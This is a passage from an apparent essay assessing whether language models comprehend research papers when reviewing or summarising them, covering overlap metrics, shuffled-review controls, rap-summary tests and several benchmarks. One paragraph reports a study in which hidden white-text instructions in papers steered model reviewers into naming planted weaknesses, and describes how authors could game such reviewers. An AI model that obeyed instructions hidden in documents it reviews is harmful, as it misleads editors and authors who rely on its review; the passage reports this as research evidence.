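One of the papers, NEFTune, introduced a training method that uses noise to make models better at following instructions. The paper acknowledged that it relied on a single benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, had not confirmed the method on larger models, had mostly used fixed settings, and could not explain why the method works. The generated review listed the same four weaknesses in the same order, and one entry began with "Paper admits".

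Ye and colleagues conclude that the models lack some independent critical thinking. The NEFTune review supports that, since a reader who worked out the weaknesses alone would be very unlikely to list the same four in the same order. The figure of 4.5 is weaker evidence, because authors often know best what is wrong with their paper, and a competent reviewer will name some of the same problems without copying. Human reviewers may also skip a weakness because the authors have already conceded it, which would widen the gap even if the model had analysed the paper as well as they had. The measured overlap also depends on whose criticisms are used as the total. When Ye and colleagues compared generated reviews with human ones, the matches made up 53% of the criticisms in the generated reviews but 19% of those in the human reviews.

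A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing. Ye and colleagues ran one for a different purpose, hiding instructions in papers in tiny white text for the model to name particular trivial weaknesses. The share of these weaknesses that appeared in the review rose from 3% to 92%. This shows that the model followed instructions, not that it copied limitations from the paper, but the same design would test for copying if a true but trivial limitation were added instead. A reviewer who understood the paper might mention that limitation too, but would not present it as a main weakness. Authors have a reason to add limitations themselves. Ye and colleagues describe how an author could disclose a missing experiment, run it while the paper is under review, and have an answer ready when the model raises the point.

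### Why shared words are a poor guide

Ye and colleagues write that models often reproduce a paper's limitations verbatim, but the NEFTune review paraphrased them. The simplest checks for copying count shared words, so they can miss paraphrases.

Such counts do show that models keep close to their sources. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected 35,626 short summaries that researchers had written about papers they cited, mostly in biology and medicine. Five open-weight models summarised the same papers from their abstracts, guided by five examples and the length of the human summary. The table shows what share of the words and word sequences in the summaries do not occur in the abstract.

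| | Researchers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| New single words | 46% | 33–40% |
| New two-word sequences | 86% | 74–82% |
| New three-word sequences | 95% | 88–93% |

Lyu and Ke also compared the order of the material. They had a model label each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions, and then estimated which of these parts each word in a summary came from. All the summaries moved roughly from background to conclusions, as abstracts do, but those by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss followed the abstract's structure more closely than the others did.

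Part of the difference may come from what the writers knew. The researchers were experts annotating the reading lists of their own articles, and they weren't limited to the abstract. For example, one abstract reports narrowing down the position of a gene region that affects milk production in cattle. The researcher's summary calls the paper a demonstration of how to apply a mapping method to farm animals. That judgement about why the paper is worth citing draws on knowledge of the field. Most of the models also wrote much longer summaries than the researchers, who averaged 25 words. But length can't explain all of the difference, because Gemma 3 averaged 29 words and only 35% of them were new.

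The finding concerns summaries, which often should stay close to the source. A review also has to criticise, and Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs’ Processing of Academic Text Input*, tested summarising and criticising separately. They gave Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 four tasks based on the introductions and conclusions of 246 articles from leading information systems journals.

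| Task | What Gemini had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Write keywords and an abstract | Human raters gave the abstracts 3.3 out of 5 for reliability |
| Comparing | Choose the better of two articles | Estimated error rate of 22–41% |
| Scoring | Grade an article from 1 to 10 | Average of 8.3, with no score below 6.0 |
| Reflecting | List up to three criticisms | Human raters gave the criticisms 3.1 out of 5 for insight |

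In a typical review, writing the opening summary is reproducing and listing the weaknesses is reflecting, so an accurate summary is weak evidence that the criticisms are good. The figures are only a rough guide to which task is harder. The raters, nearly all graduate students, judged abstracts and criticisms on different qualities, so the gap between 3.3 and 3.1 does not mean much. The error rate is based on how inconsistent Gemini's choices were, so it would not include any mistake Gemini made consistently. Gemini also had to criticise articles without seeing their methods and results.

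Li and colleagues argue that the criticisms came close to reproducing the articles. They measured this with cosine similarity, comparing how often two texts use each word and giving rare words more weight. The criticisms scored 0.59 against the text Gemini had read, and the generated abstracts scored 0.60 against the real abstracts. But even an original criticism of an article about process virtualization theory will contain those words, so a high score may show only that the review is about the right paper.

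Low scores can mislead too. The Jaccard index, another of their measures, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a paper includes the sentence "We tested only one hospital". The review sentence "Patients came from a single clinic" makes the same point but shares no words with it, so J = 0. The sentence "We tested more than one hospital" contradicts the paper, but four of the seven distinct words across the two sentences are shared, so J is about 0.57. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two valid texts about the same thing can score zero on such measures. Looking for longer matching phrases does not help. Even for DeepSeek-R1, which used the fewest new words in Lyu and Ke's study, 88% of three-word sequences were new.

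### Checking each review item against the paper

A better check compares meanings, one review item at a time.

1. Split the review into items, each with a single criticism, question or comment.
2. For each item, search the whole paper, including the discussion and appendices, for a statement with the same meaning.
3. If there is one, note what the item adds to it, such as a reason why the weakness matters or a link to a particular claim.
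4. Delete that statement from the paper, generate several new reviews, and see whether the item still appears as often as before.

The third step keeps useful criticisms from being dismissed because they start from something the paper discloses. "Follow-up lasted only six weeks" is copying, but "six weeks is too short to support the abstract's claim of a lasting benefit" uses the disclosed fact to question a conclusion. The addition must also be specific to the paper. The generated review copied the point that nobody knew why NEFTune works, then added that practitioners might therefore hesitate to adopt it, which is true of almost any unexplained method. The fourth step tests whether the model copied a criticism from the paper or can reach it independently. If the model still makes the criticism after the sentence stating it is deleted, it doesn't need that sentence, although the abstract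 or another passage may still reveal the point.

A model can do much of the searching, but people should check its matches. Ye and colleagues took their matching method from *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4 matched comments too loosely at first, so the researchers discarded pairs rated 5 or 6. When three of them judged some 12,000 pairs of comments, they found that 22% of the remaining matches were wrong and that the method had missed 12% of the real ones. Each pair compared comments from two reviews. Matching a review against a full paper may be harder, because authors often scatter their reservations through the text.

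### Remarks that would fit any paper

A stock remark passes all these checks because it does not come from the paper. The review of an empty paper described earlier consisted entirely of such remarks. A model reviewing a real paper can disguise them by adding details from it. Li and colleagues quote a criticism, headed "Lack of Theoretical Grounding", that the introduction mentions process virtualization theory without developing it. The theory's name comes from the article, but the criticism would work with any other theory in its place.

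Gemini wrote 3,690 criticisms in their study, each with a short heading. The most common headings were "lack of empirical evidence", "limited generalizability" and "limited scope of analysis". Of the 2,376 different headings, 287 occurred more than once, and together these covered about 43% of the criticisms. Some of the repetition comes from running the model five times on each article, but counting near-identical headings as different also hides some repetition. Gemini may also have complained about missing evidence because it did not receive the sections that contained the evidence.

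Liang and colleagues designed a control for stock remarks in 2023. They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, and measured the hit rate, the share of GPT-4's criticisms that a given human reviewer of the same paper also made. They then shuffled the human reviews, so that each GPT-4 review was paired with a human review of a different paper. For Nature journals, the second paper came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR, it came from the same year. If GPT-4 wrote only stock remarks, and human reviewers made the same ones, shuffling would hardly change the hit rate.

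| | Same paper | Different paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-family journals | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% |

The overlap fell sharply when GPT-4's reviews were compared with human reviews of the wrong paper, so its agreement with the human reviewers did not come mainly from remarks that fit any paper. At ICLR, however, the overlap for the wrong paper was still a tenth of the overlap for the right one. Machine learning papers resemble each other more than papers in a broad category of natural science do, so the same complaint is more likely to apply to two of them.

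The control does not rule out copying. A limitation that GPT-4 copied from one paper will rarely match a human review of another, so copied remarks make the collapse look more impressive. They can also raise the hit rate on the right paper if the human reviewer mentions the same limitation. In the same study, GPT-4 picked up 11% of the Nature comments that only one human reviewer made and 32% of those that three or more made. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 identifies major problems. That may well be true, but the problems that several reviewers notice are also the ones that authors are most likely to have admitted in the paper.

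The control can also miss stock remarks. About 69% of GPT-4's criticisms of Nature papers did not match a given reviewer's comments even on the right paper. If those were stock remarks that humans seldom make, they would match nothing before or after the shuffle, and the control would not detect them. This is plausible because GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did. The matching also required two comments to raise nearly the same concern, so a request for more datasets in protein research might not match a request for more datasets in astronomy, although both follow the same template. Pairing papers on the same narrow topic and removing topic words from each criticism before matching would make the control much harder to pass.

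Other results from the study suggest that stock remarks were common. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as humans did, but it was far less likely to comment on novelty or to request ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributes). James Zou, the study's senior author, warns in Stanford HAI's *Researchers Use GPT-4 To Generate Feedback on Scientific Manuscripts* (2023) that the feedback can be "generic" and may miss deeper technical problems.

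### Measuring what a review adds

A measure of added content should discount both copied and stock remarks. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) proposes a measure designed to estimate how much a human writer contributes beyond what a model would have written. For a peer review, the baseline is a review that a model writes from the full paper and the conference's instructions. That model can copy the paper's stated limitations, and it can supply the usual complaints because it has learned how reviews sound, so the measure could in principle discount both.

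The method breaks the review under test into separate pieces of content and has the model write a new review from them. It then calculates how predictable the new text is to the same model when the model has only the paper and the instructions:

s = (1/n) log P(text | task)

Here n is the length of the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A lower s means more surprising content. The method treats the baseline review the same way, then removes content from the review being scored, step by step, until it is no more surprising than the baseline. The final score is the share of content removed. A score of 0 means that the review was no more surprising than the baseline from the start, and 0.7 means that the method had to remove 70% of the content.

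The results on news articles are promising. With only the headline as the task, 100 human-written articles had a median score of 0.7, compared with 0.0 for articles by Llama 3.1 8B, which also did the scoring. The evidence for peer reviews is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested 200 human reviews from ICLR 2023 only with a crude version that shortens the text instead of listing its content, which leaves much of the original wording in place. Llama's own reviews scored differently from every other group, but a difference in style alone could produce that gap. The crude version gave the same result on student essays. A stricter version then placed another model's essays between Llama's and the human ones, so style had accounted for part of the gap.

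Even a version without that problem would measure surprise, not insight. In a news article about arrests in Venezuela, the content that the method ranked as most surprising was mostly specific people, places and days. A review that invented an error in the third experiment would probably score well for the same reason, whereas a correct objection that Llama also raised would add nothing to the score. Sharma and colleagues state that "value" in their title does not mean merit, and they advise against using the score for assessment. It could still help to sort review items. Those that a small model could have produced from the same paper are weak evidence of comprehension, so experts could spend their time checking the rest.

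### What human reviewers do

Human reviewers also summarise, repeat stated limitations and make stock complaints, so if these habits proved a lack of comprehension, many human specialists would fail the test too. Liang and colleagues note that authors quite often find human reviews generic as well. At ICLR 2025, the organisers tested an AI system that suggested how reviewers could make their comments more informative, clear and actionable. Zou and Thakkar (2025), in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say that authors were increasingly unhappy with low-quality reviews.

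The reply is right that a copied or stock remark does not count heavily against the model. Suppose reviewers who understand a paper repeat a given limitation 50% of the time, and reviewers who do not understand it repeat the limitation 60% of the time. A repeated limitation then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83 and lowers the chance of comprehension only from 50% to 45%. But the reply does not show that such remarks are evidence for comprehension. Editors who receive a stock review from a specialist may still assume that the specialist understood the paper, but they do so because of the specialist's training and record, and the review itself adds almost nothing.

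Human reviews also give a baseline for specificity. In the version of the 2023 study published in *NEJM AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 308 researchers rated GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. About 35% found it much less specific than most human reviews, 33% less specific than many but more specific than some, and 32% at least as specific as human reviews. The participants volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in AI, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

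For a fair comparison, the human and generated reviews should concern the same papers and contain the same number of remarks, since a longer list has more chances to match. Liang and colleagues limited the number of human comments for this reason. They found that two human reviewers overlapped by 28.58% on Nature papers and 35.25% on ICLR papers, slightly less than GPT-4 and a human did. Four people who compared the reviews of 400 Nature papers by hand found similar results, with 25% overlap between humans and 28% between GPT-4 and a human. However, the study doesn't report how often human reviewers' criticisms matched a human review of the wrong paper, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's rate of 3.91% on ICLR papers is higher or lower than theirs.

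## Rap summaries and other unusual requests

Models have trained on so many peer reviews that they can write one while drawing little on the paper itself. People therefore sometimes make a more unusual request, such as a rap that explains a new paper. If the paper appeared last week, the model has no existing rap about it to reproduce, and it can't copy the paper's sentences because they don't rhyme. The argument is that the model must work out what the paper claims and restate it in a different form.

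People who ask for a rap summary of a paper want an out-of-distribution prompt, one so unlike the training data that a ready-made answer probably doesn't exist. The model can't recite an answer, but the rap may still require very little comprehension. Raps and summaries are both familiar, and only their combination with this particular paper is new. A model could summarise the abstract, as it would for any other user, and then make the summary rhyme, without understanding the reasons the paper gives for its claims.

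Return to the invented drug trial, and suppose the abstract reports that blood pressure fell by 2 mmHg on average across four hospitals. The results section shows a fall of 8 at one hospital and none at the other three. Here is an invented couplet that needs only the abstract:

> Four hospitals, one pill, watch the pressure coming down,
> Placebo couldn't touch it, it's the best drug in town.

The first line restates the abstract. The second is a boast of the kind rappers make about nearly anything, which makes it the rap equivalent of a reviewer's stock remark. A couplet that uses the results looks different:

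> Three sites got nothing and a single site got eight,
> So the average in the abstract isn't pulling its own weight.

Both couplets rhyme, and a listener who hasn't read the paper might well prefer the first.

### How unusual is a rap?

In an online discussion from the GPT-4 era, one commenter said that base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, are bad at requests of this kind. The commenter thought it was hard to get such a model to combine skills that few human writers combine, and gave the example of "an epistemically sound rap on the benefits of blood donation". The usual remedy was to write a prompt that made text by such a rare author likely. On this account, the difficulty comes from what kind of text is likely to follow the prompt, not necessarily from a lack of information about blood donation.

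Chat models write such raps on request. That may show that they combine skills more flexibly, but the request may also no longer be out of distribution. Since late 2022, people have asked chatbots for raps about all kinds of subjects and posted the results online, so later models have probably trained on many of them.

Models can also write rhyming verse out of habit. For about a year, up to early 2024, one user asked ChatGPT every week for a non-rhyming poem and nearly always got rhyming quatrains. When the user complained, ChatGPT could correctly identify the words that rhymed, but it kept rhyming. An older, much weaker model without the same training in following instructions wrote a clumsy unrhymed poem about pizza, while GPT-4 rhymed when given the same prompt. The user theorized that ChatGPT had learned from human ratings to fall back on safe, conventional verse, partly because it processes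 text in chunks that hide how words sound.

Another user found in February 2024 that ChatGPT sometimes complied after answering a preliminary question about whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to such a request. Later that year, the first user put the success rate at closer to half. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026, so the old failures are evidence about ChatGPT at that time and not about current models. (Anyone can repeat the test with ten fresh conversations.)

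In this episode, ChatGPT rhymed even when the user had asked it not to, so rhyme in a rap summary is no sign of special effort. ChatGPT could tell which words rhymed but failed a simple request, so a model that fails an unusual request may still understand what it was asked to write about.

There is better evidence that writing verse involves more than choosing one word after another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Before the model began the second line, this activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme.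 The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the rest of the line to lead up to it.

This is good evidence of planning, because the line changed when the researchers changed the plan. But the prompt contained no document, so the result doesn't show whether the model can understand one. Planning of this kind is, if anything, a reason to score raps carefully. A model that picks the rhyme word first may choose or distort a claim to fit it, so an error in the rap could come from the need to rhyme rather than from misreading the paper.

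### Counting which claims survive

No controlled study seems to have measured how much of a scientific paper's content survives when a model turns it into a rap or poem. The available evidence consists of impressive examples, usually chosen by people who were impressed by them. A small study would not be hard to run.

The experimenter first lists ten claims from the paper, four from the abstract and six that appear only in the body. Someone who knows the paper should finalize this list before reading any raps. A scorer then checks each rap against the list. The table shows two invented raps about the drug trial.

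| Claim | Where | Rap A | Rap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 2 mmHg on average | Abstract | Yes | Yes |
| Patients received drug or placebo at random | Abstract | Yes | No |
| Four hospitals took part | Abstract | Yes | Yes |
| Side effects were mild | Abstract | Yes | No |
| Only one hospital saw any fall | Body | No | Yes |
| That hospital also gave its patients diet advice | Body | No | Yes |
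| Follow-up lasted six weeks | Body | No | Yes |
| Doubling the dose made no difference | Body | No | No |
| One patient in five dropped out | Body | No | Wrong |
| Blood pressure rose again after treatment | Body | No | No |

Rap A includes four claims, all of which could come from the abstract. Rap B includes five, three of which could not. Rap B also gets one claim wrong, perhaps by saying that one patient in five recovered. An error like that should count for more than an omission, because even a good writer has to leave things out of sixteen lines of verse.

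Some claims from the body are easy to guess, such as a short follow-up, which many trials have. The experimenter should also ask for raps from the abstract alone and count how often each of the six body claims appears in them. Suppose each claim appears in one such rap in twelve. If the guesses are independent, a rap from the abstract alone would contain three or more of the six only about 1% of the time. Rap B would then be strong evidence that the model used the body of the paper.

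However, a model could also include these claims by rhyming sentences from the results section. How the rap connects the claims is better evidence of comprehension. The hospital where blood pressure fell was also the one that gave diet advice, so the diet might explain the fall. A rap that uses the two facts to reach this conclusion shows more comprehension than one that only mentions them four lines apart. The scorer needs a separate list of such connections, also fixed in advance.

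Asking the same model for a plain prose summary of the same length would also help. If the prose includes all six body claims and makes the connection, but the rap includes only three claims, writing in verse probably caused the omissions. If both leave out the same claims, the rap was no more demanding a test than the summary, which is easier to score.

### Matching the rap to its paper

In a second test, which needs no list of claims, a reader who hasn't seen the prompt gets the rap and a set of 20 similar papers, and has to pick out the one the rap summarizes. A guesser would be right 5% of the time. With ten raps, each with its own set of 20 papers, a guesser would get three or more right only about 1% of the time.

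If the rap summarizes a drug trial and the other 19 papers are about astronomy, the word "placebo" is enough to identify the right paper. All 20 should therefore be trials of blood pressure drugs, preferably with similar designs, and the experimenter should remove the drug's name and any place names from the rap. This is a stricter version of the control for stock remarks that compares reviews with reviews of other papers.

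Even then, a correct match is strong evidence that a rap isn't generic, but very weak evidence that the model did more than rhyme the abstract's key terms. Suppose readers correctly match 95% of raps by models that understood the paper. They would correctly match a generic rap that fits all 20 papers 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio favoring comprehension is 19. But they might correctly match a rap made only from the abstract's key terms 90% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.06. Starting from even odds, a match would raise the probability of comprehension to 95% in the first case and 51% in the second.

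The matching test is more useful when the model writes half the raps from the abstract alone and half from the whole paper. If readers match both kinds equally well, the rest of the paper added nothing that helped them. The set could also include papers with very similar abstracts but different detailed results, so that readers need those results to identify the source.

### Unusual requests with checkable answers

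Rap summaries take some effort to check because a rap has no correct answer. Other unusual requests are very easy to check, such as a sequence of 20 words in which particular words must repeat a set number of times. An early ChatGPT user reported many failed attempts at a puzzle like this, but such puzzles test counting and don't involve a document. A useful test of comprehension needs an answer that can be checked and that a model can't get right without using what the document says.

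For the drug trial, one could ask what the average fall would have been without the one successful hospital. The answer isn't in the paper, and the question is unlikely to be in the training data. If the four hospitals were equally large, the answer is zero, since the other three saw no change. This question is less entertaining than a request for a rap, but anyone can check the answer. A model that knows only the abstract would probably say 2, because most trials would give a similar average without one of their sites.

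The benchmark CL-bench applies the same principle on a large scale. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models are unlikely to have, and 1,899 tasks that require it. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. Others alter real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions, so that a model relying on prior knowledge would answer incorrectly. The rest come from very specialised or very recent sources. Experts worked for about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

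Tasks have 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. In early 2026, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them.

With a no-document baseline this low, a success has a likelihood ratio of about 26 and raises a 50% probability to 96%. A failure has a ratio of about 0.77 and lowers it only to about 43.5%. The calculation rules out prior knowledge but not copying, because a model can pass some tasks by finding the right provision in the context and restating it. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, which are like looking things up in a manual. They did substantially worse on legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and applying principles to a messy situation.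 One model's score was over 25 percentage points lower.

### What a low score on CL-bench means

The scoring is too strict for GPT-5.1's 23.7% to be read as the share of contexts it understood, because an answer that misses any criterion scores zero, even if it is mostly correct. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of tasks with 16.6 criteria. Failures tend to cluster, so GPT-5.1's success rate per criterion may have been lower than 92%.

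Scores on a sister benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), depend heavily on how many criteria an answer must meet. Its tasks are different, drawn from everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of them when it had to meet every criterion, and about 77% when it had to meet only about 60% of the criteria. Neither threshold is right for testing comprehension, because the first fails someone who missed a single detail but may have understood everything else, and the second passes someone who missed 40% of the criteria and may have missed the point.

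Some failures also have little to do with comprehension. Format errors occurred in 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers on CL-bench, often along with other errors. In one task, GPT-5.2 computed the correct angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't state the units of the position variables or justify its assumption about the field's direction. A failure by Gemini 3 Pro reveals more about comprehension. It had to write a drone delivery procedure from a manual for a user who demanded a function that would override the safety checks. It correctly refused because the manual contains no such function. But its alternative procedure left out the mandatory airspace request, even though its own explanation mentioned the error code for omitting it, so it had in some sense taken in the rule but didn't apply it.

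Later work suggests that many failures are lapses of this kind. In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had four open models first turn the context into a checklist of rules and write small programs to test answers against it. Each model then drafted an answer and corrected it if the programs found at least two violations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with a separate count for the 199 tasks that involve finding patterns in data or working in a simulated environment.

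| Model | All tasks, alone | All tasks, with checks | Data and simulation, alone | Data and simulation, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 4.5 |

The models had not changed, so the extra successes came from tasks within their ability that they had been getting wrong. Part of the original score therefore measured how well a model keeps track of many rules at once. But with the checks, all four models did slightly or clearly worse on data and simulation, though for Kimi K2.5 the drop amounts to a single task. A checklist can remind a model of a rule stated in the context but can't supply a conclusion that the model has to infer from the data, and a reviewer needs that kind of inference to judge whether a paper's results support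 its claims.

None of these scores comes from the leading models of late 2026, so current models may score higher. There is also no human score for comparison, so it is unclear whether 23.7% is far below what a careful reader would achieve. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material would be biased test subjects, while other people might lack the background to follow it.

### Questions from real reviews

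CL-bench tests new knowledge in general, and few of its contexts are research papers. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to peer review. It draws on public exchanges in which reviewers criticised computer science papers and the authors replied. Models split each exchange into separate points and rewrote them as questions and answers. For the test set, human annotators checked that the final version of the paper contained each answer. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers from 2024. Some are about what a term means or how a method works, and others are about why an experiment came out as it did. About a quarter of the questions in the whole benchmark are true-or-false questions about a claim.

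For the open questions, AI judges rate each answer for correctness, completeness and conciseness. The main score combines the first two:

F = 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness)

A second score multiplies F by conciseness, expressed as a fraction of the maximum. GPT-5 got 68.2 for F and 54.9% of the maximum for conciseness, for a reported score of 37.46. A model whose answers were all correct and complete but as wordy as GPT-5's would score only about 55, so 37.46 is not the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly.

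| Model | Correct and complete (F) | Concise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | 52.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3 | 48.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | 35.2 | 78.6 | 27.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly matched GPT-5.2 on content, but its combined score was much lower because its answers averaged over 3,900 characters, compared with about 830 for the reference answers. The researchers attribute long answers to a limited ability to understand the papers, but their own training experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests otherwise. After training on the benchmark's questions, the model's combined score rose by more than ten points because its answers became shorter, though they were no more correct or complete. For judging comprehension, 68.2 is therefore the more useful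 of GPT-5's two figures.

The F score of Qwen3's large model fell from 56.3 to 20.2 when the model received the pages as images instead of text. A low score may therefore mean that the model could not read the page, rather than that it failed to follow the argument.

A high score may reflect what a model learned about a paper in training rather than what it understood from reading it. The researchers chose most of the accepted papers for having at least 50 citations, and the test set includes well-known ones such as *AnimateDiff* and *Eureka*. Chen and colleagues reply that newer models, which have had more chance to see the papers, do not consistently score higher. That argument is indirect, because newer models differ in many other ways. Asking the same questions without the papers, as CL-bench did with its tasks, would be a much better test.

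A model can also copy its answers, because the annotators made sure that the paper contains every one. One question asks for the rank and learning rate used in training, so the model only has to find two numbers. A model can even look up why the authors made a choice if they added their reply to the final version, as they often do. The original reviewer had to notice that the explanation was missing, but the model may be reading a version that includes it.

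The reference answers can also be less perceptive than a model's. For example, one reviewer asked why RAFT, a method for training models to answer questions from retrieved documents, was not tested on tasks such as question answering that requires reasoning. The reference answer repeats the authors' defence that such tasks were outside the paper's scope. When GPT-5 read the paper as text, it objected that RAFT had been tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, so part of the premise was wrong. When it read the pages as images, it mostly accepted the premise, and the researchers praise that kind of answer for agreeing with the reference. A grader who compares answers only with what the authors said could mark the model down for noticing something the reviewer had missed.

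## Editing the argument and comparing the two reviews

A paired comparison asks for ordinary reviews of two versions of a paper, whereas an unusual request changes the task and keeps the paper the same. In the earlier drug trial example, blood pressure fell at only one of four hospitals, the one that also gave patients diet advice. Suppose the authors conclude that they can't tell whether the drug or the diet caused the fall, and an experimenter changes only that conclusion, so that it credits the drug. This is a soundness-critical edit, because the evidence doesn't support the new conclusion. In another copy, the experimenter only changes American spelling to British, which is a soundness-neutral edit. A reviewer who followed the argument should object to the first copy and treat the second like the original.

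Comparing reviews of the original and edited versions of a paper gives better evidence of comprehension than a single review. The model brings the same stock remarks and prior knowledge to both versions, and can copy the same stated limitations from each. These can make both reviews look expert, but they can't easily make the reviews differ, so a difference must come from the edit or from chance. A difference isn't evidence of comprehension if the model only copied the altered sentence into its summary. The review of the edited version has to raise a new objection or judge the paper less sound.

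Chance is a real problem, since a model may review the same text differently each time. The neutral copy shows how much a review changes when nothing important has:

effect of the flaw = average(R_critical − R_original) − average(R_neutral − R_original)

R can be any measurable feature of a review, such as its score. If the false causal claim lowers the score by 0.1 and the new spelling also lowers it by 0.1, the effect of the flaw is zero.

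### Breaking a paper's logic on purpose

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built the most careful test of this kind. They treat a paper's argument as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. The paper is sound only if every link holds. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can mostly check the later links from the paper alone, so those links are well suited to testing comprehension.

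The researchers took accepted papers from leading AI and language-processing conferences and assumed their logic was sound. GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's findings, conclusions and results, and the links between them, then broke a link in one of three places.

| Target | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech models | It beats all existing models |
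| Conclusion | Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 5% | It rose by 5%, with an even greater gain of 7% that no experiment supports |
| Result | ChatGPT had a consistency score of 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

To damage a finding, the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped the conditions under which a claim held. It then revised the passages that stated the claim to match. An AI judge rejected edits that failed the requirements. For comparison, another model, Phi-4, made four kinds of neutral edit: switching between active and passive voice, switching between British and American spelling, adding small language mistakes, and disturbing the layout. The final set has 391 critical and 540 neutral versions of 133 papers.

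Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 of the critical versions. They judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91% were plausible and 79% changed no more than necessary. But their agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness was only 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some edits, such as inserting the word "significant", were open to interpretation. The researchers disagreed even with the edits highlighted, so if a reviewer doesn't mention such an edit, that is not strong evidence that the reviewer failed to understand the paper.

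Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews on three measures: the number of points about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. After a critical edit the first should rise and the other two should fall. For each measure and each reviewing system they fitted a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

D = b₀ + b₁ × critical + u + e

D is the difference between the review of an edited version and the review of the original, and "critical" is 1 for a soundness-critical edit and 0 for a neutral one. The term u is specific to each paper, so that seven edited versions of one unusual paper don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence, and e is the remaining noise. The analysis tests whether b₁, the effect of the flaw, differs from zero.

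They tested twelve systems. Most were general models with a reviewing prompt, among them GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. TreeReviewer splits the work between several copies of a model, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer use models with extra training on peer reviews. None of the twelve showed a significant effect on any measure. Two of the 36 p-values were below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests, which is about as many as chance would produce.

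### How much the test could have missed

A missing effect could also mean that the measures were too blunt to find one. To rule this out, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer called ORACLE. It paraphrases GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for each edited version. If the edit was critical, it also adds a comment about the flaw and lowers the score. They then expressed the effect of the flaw as a multiple of the ordinary variation:

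z = |average critical change − average neutral change| / standard deviation of the neutral changes

Averaged over the three measures, ORACLE's z was 1.702. The best real system, Reviewer2, reached 0.126, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.078.

ORACLE shows that the measures detect a flaw when the rest of the review stays the same, but real reviews change in many other ways. The researchers checked how many statements the reviews of neutrally edited papers shared with the reviews of the originals. If each review had ten statements, the two would share about seven for GPT-4o-mini, the steadiest system, and about four for DeepReviewer. ORACLE, which only paraphrases, kept nearly all of them. Its high z is therefore partly due to how little its reviews otherwise vary, and it doesn't show whether the test would detect one added criticism in a review that also replaces half its other points.

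With 391 critical and 540 neutral versions, and treating the reviews as independent, the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose the number of points about research logic has a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), and a system adds one point whenever it spots the flaw. Spotting every flaw would shift the average by half a standard deviation, which the test would almost certainly detect. Spotting one in five would shift it by a tenth, which the test would probably miss. The result is therefore good evidence that none of these systems reliably reacted to broken logic, but much weaker evidence that they never did.

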